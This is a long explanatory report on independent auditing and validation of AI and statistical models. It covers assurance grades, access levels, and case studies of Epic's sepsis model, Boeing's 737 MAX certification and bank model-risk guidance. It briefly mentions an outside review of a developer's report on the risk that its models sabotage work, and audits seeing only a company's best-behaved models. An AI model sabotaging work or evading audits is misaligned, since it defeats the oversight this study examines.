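# Independent AI Auditing: Separating Model Developers from Validators and Certifiers

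## Who builds, who tests and who certifies an AI model

Independent AI auditing is the examination of AI models and the organisations behind them by people who had no part in building the models and who report their findings to someone else. It follows the pattern of older trades, in which accountants check a company's books before investors rely on them and laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them. In AI, the developer (the organisation or team that builds and trains a model) has mostly judged its own product. *Auditing large language models* (2023), an early academic plan for auditing the models behind chatbots, describes an audit as gathering and weighing evidence about an entity, systematically and independently, and then reporting the results to the people concerned.

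*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to expose its faults) interchangeably. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), published by two international standards organisations, provides a stricter vocabulary for all kinds of testing and certification, and most of it applies to AI.

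### One model, from training to use

A hospital might use a model to score patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 66% of US hospitals used predictive models of this general sort in 2025. Among those hospitals, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records, 68% had models from other firms, and 55% had built some themselves.

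Suppose the records supplier is the developer. Its engineers collect several years of patient records as training data and adjust the model until its scores match what happened to those patients. They also hold back some records, score them with the model, and count the errors. So far, the same team has built and tested the model.

A validator is a person or team that assesses a model it did not build. An internal validator works for the same company as the developer. Here that would be a separate group at the supplier, which reruns the engineers' tests and looks for types of patients for whom the model performs poorly.

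The hospital, as buyer, has its own reason to test a model, because its patients may differ from those in the training data. The records company Epic sold a sepsis model that performed far worse in outside tests than in its advertised results. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports an AUROC of 0.63 in outside testing. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who does not, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Many hospitals still skip this testing. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of hospitals using machine learning in 2024 said they checked their models' accuracy and 56.9% said they checked for bias, both up from 2023.

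An auditor is an outside validator who checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports the results to others. For the sepsis model, the auditor might recompute the advertised accuracy on new patients, then review the documents behind the decision to release it. A certification body goes further by issuing a certificate that a product or a management system meets a standard. A management system is the set of policies and procedures by which an organisation runs an activity; ISO 9001, which covers quality, is the best-known standard for one. In 2026 the Joint Commission, a US body that inspects hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

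Under EU law, some certifiers are called notified bodies, which member states designate to assess products. They take part in some conformity assessments, in which a maker shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists medical diagnosis and decision support among the uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. US lawmakers have a different kind of certifier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a state designates or licenses to assess AI systems against set criteria.

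The remaining two roles, the accreditation body and the regulator, don't require examining the model. The accreditation body assesses certifiers and auditors, and formally recognises those it finds competent and impartial. The regulator enforces the law and can penalise whoever breaks it.

### Measuring, checking, judging, attesting

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most capable models, uses "assessment" as the general term for several activities, including evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures, for example, what share of sepsis cases the model catches and how many false alarms it raises. Verification checks a particular claim. If the supplier states that it tested the model at three hospitals whose records it had kept out of training, someone can check the logs to see whether it did.

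ISO/IEC further distinguish verification from validation. Verification concerns past events, such as last year's test results, while validation concerns whether a claim about an intended use is plausible, for instance that the model will work on a children's ward where it hasn't been tried.

An auditor gathers evidence and judges how far something meets requirements set beforehand. "The model misses 12% of cases" is an evaluation result, which becomes an audit finding when the auditor compares it with a preset limit of 10%. Much of what the AI field calls auditing does not fit this definition well, because it is an open-ended search for problems. *Auditing large language models* addresses this by distinguishing compliance audits, which compare an entity with set standards, from risk audits, which examine how a system works and what could go wrong. It argues that compliance audits alone would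 give too little assurance for language models, because standards were still missing and the models had too many uses.

Certification is the last step, and only a third party can do it. A supplier that announces its own conformity with a standard has made a declaration rather than a certification, however thorough the testing behind it. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, carries no legal guarantee by itself.

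### First, second and third parties

The same test can deserve more or less trust depending on who ran it. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the model or anyone under its control, including the internal validator and even an outside consultant whom the provider hires and directs. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the model, such as the hospital. ISO/IEC also puts regulators in this group, reasoning that they represent users. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the model.

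The labels describe a tester's relationship to a particular model, so the same organization can be a first party for one model and a second party for another. A hospital is a first party when it tests a sepsis model it built, and a second party when it tests one it bought.

A third-party auditor is not necessarily independent or impartial. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm that nobody controls may still lack impartiality because it wants next year's contract. Bogen therefore treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on whether the developer decides which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask and whether anyone publishes the answers. By that measure, some third-party assessments are not very independent. Internal audits are still useful because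 insiders know where to look and can get a fault fixed before release, though Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders rarely learn what these audits found.

### How sure the auditor is

Accountants use two standard grades of assurance to tell readers how far they can rely on a conclusion. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, distinguishes the grades by the evidence behind them. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, for example that the supplier's accuracy figure is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner runs fewer tests or draws smaller samples, then states a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to light to suggest the figure is materially wrong. The size of error that counts as material is the same for both grades, and neither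 eliminates the risk of a wrong conclusion.

A reader who skims can easily mistake the negative form for confirmation that nothing is wrong. The negative form is even weaker when the subject is new. Limited work on a company's half-year accounts can rely on inquiries and comparisons because the auditor already knows the books from the annual audit and double-entry bookkeeping cross-checks the figures. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet. A developer's safety claims are probably closer to the spreadsheet, so it is even more important for the auditor to describe plainly what work supports the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues extend the two grades into a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers).

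### Model, system or organisation

An auditor also has to decide whether to examine the model, the system or the organisation. The model is the trained mathematics that turns a patient's record into a score. The system is the model plus everything around it, including the feed of laboratory results, the score that triggers an alarm and the screen a nurse reads. The organisation is the company or hospital that makes these decisions and is responsible for them. *Auditing large language models* proposes a separate audit for each, called a model audit, an application audit and a governance audit.

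A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next. If the hospital lowers the alarm threshold, the model is still the one the auditor tested, but nurses may face so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole system from a correct finding about one part. They describe several causes. A company may run dozens of models and the auditor may see only the best-behaved. Or the company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer describes the system in use.

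The reverse error is to treat an organisation's certificate as evidence about the AI models it uses. The Joint Commission's certificate covers a hospital's governance, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the programme does not evaluate individual AI products. A certified hospital could therefore be running a poor sepsis model, although its certificate is evidence that someone there is responsible for noticing the problem.

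### What the auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access now in common use and the tests each one permits.

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Scoring on test cases; attacks by hand or by automated trial and error |
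| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and all internal activity, with freedom to retrain | Attacks calculated from the model's internals; study of its mechanisms; retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Review of methods and data; tests aimed at likely weak points |

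The first three levels build on one another, so an auditor with white-box access can do everything that black-box access allows. Outside-the-box access is separate, since a person could read every document about the sepsis model and never be able to run it. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes black-box access the minimum for any audit, as the source of concrete evidence about the particular system. Casper and colleagues object to stopping there. With black-box access, an auditor can run the model on ten thousand patients and compare its scores with what happened to them, but cannot tell whether the developer trained the model on some of those patients, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

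Sources classify access to training data inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically excludes it. Brundage and colleagues list it under white-box access in their glossary but under outside-the-box access elsewhere in the document. An auditor whose contract promises "white-box access" may therefore receive all of the model's weights but none of its training data.

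Brundage and colleagues think an auditor may also request system logs, board minutes, the emails in which managers approved a release, reports of earlier audits, users' complaints, signed statements from management, and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, would put the interviews first. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and said, "These auditors need access to people, primarily." A right of access also doesn't help when a record was never kept. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard record-keeping about training data as slow and optional work.

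### From developers' own reports to outside checks

Research on AI auditing dates from about 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*. Outsiders without privileged access carried out some of the best-known early audits. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. New York City later required companies that use AI in employment decisions to have independent audits.

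Developers of large language models adopted independent testing later. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, developers did most evaluations of unreleased and proprietary systems themselves and chose what to disclose. A few had given outside auditors little more than black-box access. Government institutes in Britain and the United States then began testing models before release, and developers fixed some of the problems they found. By the end of 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR had reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's systems. These cases were exceptions, and Brundage and colleagues judged that most outside evaluators still had the same access as any customer, and that even those given more access seldom had it for more than a few weeks.

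Pressure for outside audits came from both government and industry in 2026. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) catalogued state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. By the autumn, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, three US states had "laid the foundation" for outside audits. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish, though the company could redact sensitive material. Krywko noted that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

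The White House and the AI companies then reached an accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in it and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so Desai also has a commercial interest in the question. On 6 December Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

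## The case for and against separating developers from validators

The AI companies that agreed to hire outside auditors already employ people who test their models. A separate validator is worth the extra money and time only if it finds faults that the developer's own testers would miss or play down, or if buyers who would not believe the developer will believe the validator. Supporters of separation give four reasons to expect this, which rest on different mechanisms and do not all call for the same kind of validator.

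### Four reasons to separate

The most familiar reason for separating developers from validators is commercial pressure. Delaying a release immediately hurts the company, and often the career of whoever caused the delay. A fault that testing missed may never surface, and if it does, much of the harm falls on patients or other users. A manager who answers for both the launch date and the safety decision will therefore tend to launch in doubtful cases. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams at AI companies to narrow their tests or sign off early. This can happen without anyone lying, because a tester can pick an easier test, or stop looking after the first good result, and sincerely think that was enough. The remedy is to give the safety decision to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. A separate team inside the company meets that condition only partly,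 as does an outside auditor whom the developer pays.

Even without the pressure, builders would still share assumptions. Engineers decide what data to collect and what counts as a correct answer, and they usually test the model using the same decisions. If one of those decisions is wrong, the model and the test contain the same mistake, so the score looks good and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Brundage and colleagues also cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. A validator who starts from different assumptions can catch such errors. That validator could even work for the same company, but must be free to design new tests rather than rerun the developer's.

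A third problem is that buyers can't tell whether a developer has tested its model well. Suppose two suppliers both advertise a thoroughly tested sepsis model, but only one has paid for the testing. A hospital that can't tell them apart has no reason to pay the careful supplier more. That supplier must then accept lower profits or cut its testing, and over time the market fills with poorly tested products. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in AI. A validator whom buyers trust lets the careful supplier prove that its model was tested, and saves each hospital from repeating the whole investigation. This only works if the validator's findings reach the buyers.

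The remaining argument is that testing is a separate skill. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the German inspection bodies known as TÜV to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. A trained inspector could have caught the defect in time, but routine checks were still rare. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Inspectors who see many companies' boilers learn which faults recur, and Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditors to learn the same way. An auditor who has found a weakness in one developer's most advanced model would know to look for it in a less advanced competitor's models when that competitor catches up.

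Specialisation alone, however, is a weak argument for independence, because a developer could hire expert testers and still direct their work and keep the results private. Government institutes have found faults in unreleased models, so outsiders can add something, but it is unclear whether they succeeded because they were independent, thought differently or were good at testing. Individual cases show the reasons more clearly.

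### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula that turned items in a patient's record into a risk score from 0 to 100. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

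In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with outcomes for patients at the university's hospital, which used the model. The retrospective study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Because Michigan was a customer, this was a second-party test rather than a third-party audit, but the researchers had not built the model and could choose their own definition of success.

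That freedom mattered. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. The case closely fits the argument about shared assumptions, because nothing in Singh's account suggests that commercial pressure caused the error, and more testing by Epic with the same definition would not have exposed it.

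The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's own suspicion could raise the score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment. The model had fewer orders and results to use that early, which may explain part of the last drop, but an alert is of little use once the doctor has begun treatment.

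Epic replied with a common objection to outside testing, that outsiders know less about the system than its developers. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, skipped the tuning that should come before use, and set the alert threshold too low for ordinary ward staff. The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital did send alerts at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more patients. Epic also noted that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. That would be a real benefit, though these patients were about one in 38 of those who triggered an alert.

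Epic's argument about local conditions was better supported. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the first version did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Therefore, neither Michigan's figure of 0.63 nor Epic's own figures can represent every hospital.

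In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals could tune on their own records. It used a more flexible type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same patients at four health systems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at a fifth health system.

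| Version | Who measured it | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 405,000 encounters used in development and validation | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong, Otles and colleagues | 38,455 stays at Michigan | 0.63 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues, before any sign of treatment | 77,582 stays at Michigan | 0.47 |
| 1 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 encounters at four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
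| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 encounters at four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Dutta and colleagues, under three definitions of sepsis | 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham | 0.85–0.94 |

Outside tests of the second version produced results that roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, two of the researchers who had criticised the first version, took part in the test at four health systems. Their involvement makes the favourable result more convincing, which shows how a developer can gain from a validator it does not control.

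The new results also need to be read with care. Clinicians at the four health systems saw the model's alerts during the test. An alert could have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians. The four-site study also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. False alarms were still common despite the good AUROC. Staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours.

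Credible information about a product does not guarantee that buyers will act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three after the second version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. Some may have had good local results or found it costly to switch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Epic's error could have happened even if its testers were under no pressure. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of the argument about incentives, because Boeing employees checked the aircraft their company was selling.

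The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The agency has limited staff, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work. Under a programme set up in 2005, a unit of Boeing's own employees carried out inspections and tests on the FAA's behalf and judged whether designs complied with the rules. The FAA was then supposed to review their work according to risk and issue the certificate. Other countries' regulators also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best.

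The FAA intended to delegate the certification of familiar, low-risk designs and handle new or safety-critical ones itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how far the FAA departed from this. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

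The aircraft's new MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, even though the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor data. He did not pass them to the FAA, and no rule required him to. Boeing did not adequately change the design. In an internal survey that November, 39% of Boeing's representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The Senate Commerce Committee also heard from whistleblowers that Boeing had not listened to its own specialist engineers, and it described "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff.

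Someone with the right expertise had noticed the problem, so this was not simply a blind spot. But he had no duty to report it outside the company and not enough standing to get the design changed. The case also supports the objection that outsiders know less, because the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. That is a reason to give outsiders better access and keep skilled validators inside the company, rather than to let the developer decide alone. Banks try to combine inside knowledge with independence by keeping model validators on staff but outside the development team.

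The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates the department's own agencies, similarly found that the programme's structure did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. In August 2021, after the crashes, the FAA told Boeing that the company's culture still appeared to hinder the unit's members "from communicating openly with the FAA" (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

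This evidence doesn't show how often delegation fails, because the House committee examined only Boeing's programme. The committee noted that flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, when the FAA also relied heavily on manufacturers' staff. The case is stronger evidence against delegating a new, safety-critical feature to people under pressure than against delegation in general.

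Moving every task to the FAA would not have been enough either. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even while the FAA was retesting the MAX after the crashes.

### Responsibility and false comfort

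A developer may also take less care once someone else signs off. Its engineers may come to rely on the outside check to catch faults, and put their effort into passing it. Boeing's conduct gives this some support. In a simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test data with the FAA, and was not required to. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules.

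But the FAA had relied on Boeing at least as much as Boeing relied on the FAA, so the case doesn't clearly show that an outside signature made the developer careless. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may instead fix problems earlier. Neither side offers much direct evidence from AI. The best protection is probably to keep the developer responsible for harm even if the validator has approved the product, so that passing the review is never a substitute for making the product safe. That rule makes the objection much weaker.

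False comfort is harder to deal with, because a misleading certificate can be worse than none. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the MAX, which would have stayed on the ground without a certificate. Airlines and passengers could reasonably have taken the certificate to mean that someone independent understood the aircraft's new software, but they would have been wrong.

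Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, see a similar danger in AI. They attribute the MAX crashes mainly to failures in how parts of a system, including pilots untrained in countering the software's errors, worked together. Almost two-thirds of the 58 works they reviewed on auditing AI systems beyond the model proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. They also cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model, while only 3% examine the full system. People who read an audit of only the model may therefore assume too much about the system around it.

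The better an auditor's reputation, the more harm such a misunderstanding can do. It may also have legal consequences. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could help companies show that they took reasonable care before using a model. If courts accepted shallow audits as evidence of this, companies could get the legal protection without taking the care. A stated assurance level helps, but many buyers will read only that the model passed. This objection therefore still holds, most strongly against cheap, narrow audits.

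### Delay and cost

Separation also delays useful models. A hospital may go without a good sepsis alert for months while a validator checks it. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds that outside reviews can be expensive, expose confidential information and damage a company's reputation. If only careful developers accept outside review, their less careful rivals gain an advantage, which is why Brundage and colleagues want most of the industry to take part.

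The two cases show how damaging late discovery can be. The Michigan results came out three years after Epic released its model, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The MAX had been out of service for 18 months when the House committee reported, far longer than a closer look at one piece of software would probably have taken. But these comparisons favour review because they leave out reviews that delay a sound product and find nothing. Across an industry, those delays could do more harm than the reviews prevent, especially for products whose faults are minor and easy to reverse.

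The usual answer is to review risky changes closely and let routine ones through. The FAA had that policy, but it failed partly because Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny from the regulator. A developer that classifies its own changes can avoid independent review by labeling risky ones routine, so the classification also needs an independent check.

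## How companies separate testing from development internally

Banks had to separate model builders from model checkers long before AI companies did. They use models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses, and a bad model can cost a bank money for years before anyone notices. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which told banks how to check their models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter.

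### Effective challenge

The central idea is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are better when the validator had no part in building the model and when the bank ties the validator's pay to the quality of the review. Competence includes technical skill and knowledge of the business that will use the model. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. The Boeing representative who raised concerns about MCAS seems to have had the competence but not the influence.

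The regulators told banks to judge independence by what validators do and what happens as a result, not simply by whether they form a separate team. Developers could run some of the validation tests, since they know the model best, provided that someone independent reviewed the work critically and did further validation. In the regulators' view, one sign that validators have influence is a record of cases in which the bank changed or restricted a model because of their work.

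They were also wary of relying on a model's users for criticism. A lending manager will complain about a model that turns away good customers but has little reason to question one that makes the manager's own results look good.

### A credit model goes through validation

Validation under the 2011 guidance has three parts. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins to use the model, and checks that it still works and that staff use it as intended. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the parts fit together.

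A bank has built a model that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The developers trained it on 200,000 personal loans made in branches. The lending division wants to use it for branch and online applicants, starting next month. A validator in the risk department has to review it first.

The validator begins with the design. The developers justify their choice of variables well, and a small change in an applicant's income moves the score only slightly, which suggests the model is stable. But every borrower in the training data had visited a branch, and most had held an account for years, while online applicants are mostly new to the bank. The developers assumed the model would work equally well for online applicants and never tested that assumption.

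The validator then takes 20,000 loans from a later period, including 2,000 from an online trial in which staff approved each loan by hand. Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that its developers didn't use. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that records held back from the original data are no substitute for back-testing. One reason is that those records come from the same period and the same kinds of customer as the rest of the original data. The bank had decided in advance that actual defaults could exceed the forecast by at most 20%, both overall and for each group of customers.

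| Loans | Number | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults | Excess over forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 18,000 | 540 | 531 | None |
| Online | 2,000 | 60 | 120 | 100% |
| All | 20,000 | 600 | 651 | 8.5% |

The model passes overall but fails for online borrowers, who defaulted twice as often as it predicted. The gap can't plausibly be bad luck, because if the forecast were right, a group of 2,000 would rarely have more than about 80 defaults. The problem didn't show in the overall figure because only a tenth of the test loans were online. The lending division expects half of its new loans to be online, so for every 10,000 new loans, the bank would plan for 300 defaults and get about 450.

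The validator therefore blocks the model for online lending until the developers fix it, but allows it in branches. This follows the 2011 guidance, under which a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If the developers can't fix the faults within the model's basic design, the bank should reject the model.

The head of lending, who has promised an online launch, appeals the validator's block to the chief risk officer, to whom the validator reports. The chief risk officer might lift the block if they worked for the head of lending or earned a bonus on new loans. Neither is true at this bank, and the chief risk officer upholds the block, which delays the launch.

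The developers retrain the model with the 2,000 trial loans included. Because those loans are now training data, the validator tests the new version on 1,500 later loans. The model forecasts 84 defaults and 90 occur, 7% more than forecast, so the bank approves it.

Three months after the launch, a routine check of the data feed shows that the web form sends monthly income to a field that the model reads as annual income. The model hasn't changed, but its scores for online applicants are wrong. Only monitoring can catch this sort of fault. Validators also track overrides, cases where staff ignore the score. If the staff's decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs more work. The 2011 guidance told banks to review each model at least once a year.

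### What US regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation, though Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that it covers those parts far more briefly.

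Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. The regulators have removed incentives from the definition and dropped their advice on validators' pay. They still mention that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but leave each bank to deal with this. They have also dropped the annual review and the explicit duties of boards of directors.

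Two other changes could matter more in a dispute like the one over online lending. The 2011 guidance let a bank use a model before full validation if, for instance, it lacked data. The new guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to do so, provided that the bank explains the model's limitations to those concerned and adds suitable controls. The head of lending could argue that the launch date was such a need. A bank may also classify a model as immaterial, and then do little more than list and monitor it. The guidance doesn't call for an independent check of that classification, and the same gap let MCAS escape closer scrutiny.

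A reasonable argument for the looser approach is that a large bank may have hundreds of minor models, and validating them takes time away from the few that could ruin the bank. The regulators also wrote that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk function, which is close to what they said in 2011. But an outsider can check who validators report to more easily than how rigorous their work is.

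The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. It covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that drafts advice for loan officers. The agencies excluded these technologies because they are new and changing quickly, and they expect banks to work out suitable controls themselves. The agencies also planned to ask the industry for information on the subject, but had not yet done so when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the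 Era of AI* in July 2026. So the best-developed American guidance on internal validation doesn't cover the main products of frontier developers.

### Stricter separation in Britain

British regulators ask for more. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. These banks must show that validators report to different managers from those who oversee the developers and the executives who own the models. Validators must also be able to take concerns to the board or its committees, and a named senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement.

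The PRA also expects validators to reassess the risk classification that each model's owner has assigned. The American guidance lacks this independent check.

SS1/23 has no exemption for generative AI. It covers models "regardless of technology", and its definition includes models with qualitative outputs, while the American definition covers only those that produce quantitative estimates. The PRA made only small changes in April 2026, the month of the American revision. In *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), it clarified the existing policy and told the same banks to assess their stress-test models against that policy.

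In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told 21 firms that it had found banks whose AI models did not have the risk ratings that the banks' own policies required (*Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025). For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the bank's list of models showed some as low. The PRA also warned that a check every six months may be too infrequent for a model that keeps adjusting itself, and suggested that banks prepare fallback models and, in extreme cases, kill switches.

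Generative AI poses a more basic difficulty, because validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and this isn't feasible for the most complex models. In the Bank of England's (2026) discussions with banks and insurers, several participants said that their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI spreads, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. Of the three parts of validation, conceptual soundness would count for less, and the other two would have to make up for it. Frontier developers face the same problem with every model they build.

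### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly describe three lines of defence. The first is the business itself, including the lending division and the developers, who are responsible for the models they build and use. The second is the risk function, where the validators usually work. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs.

Internal auditors don't normally validate the model again. In the example, they would sample online loans from the months when the model was blocked to see whether anyone had used it anyway. The PRA also expects auditors to verify that validators have the expertise, standing and incentives to give an unbiased opinion. It expects the auditors to report their findings to the board.

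Internal auditors are a useful extra line of defense because validators can become too friendly with developers after years of working together, or stop raising objections because managers ignore them. Someone who examines only the model would miss this. Internal auditors can look at several years of reviews and ask why, say, 60 of them led to no change in any model.

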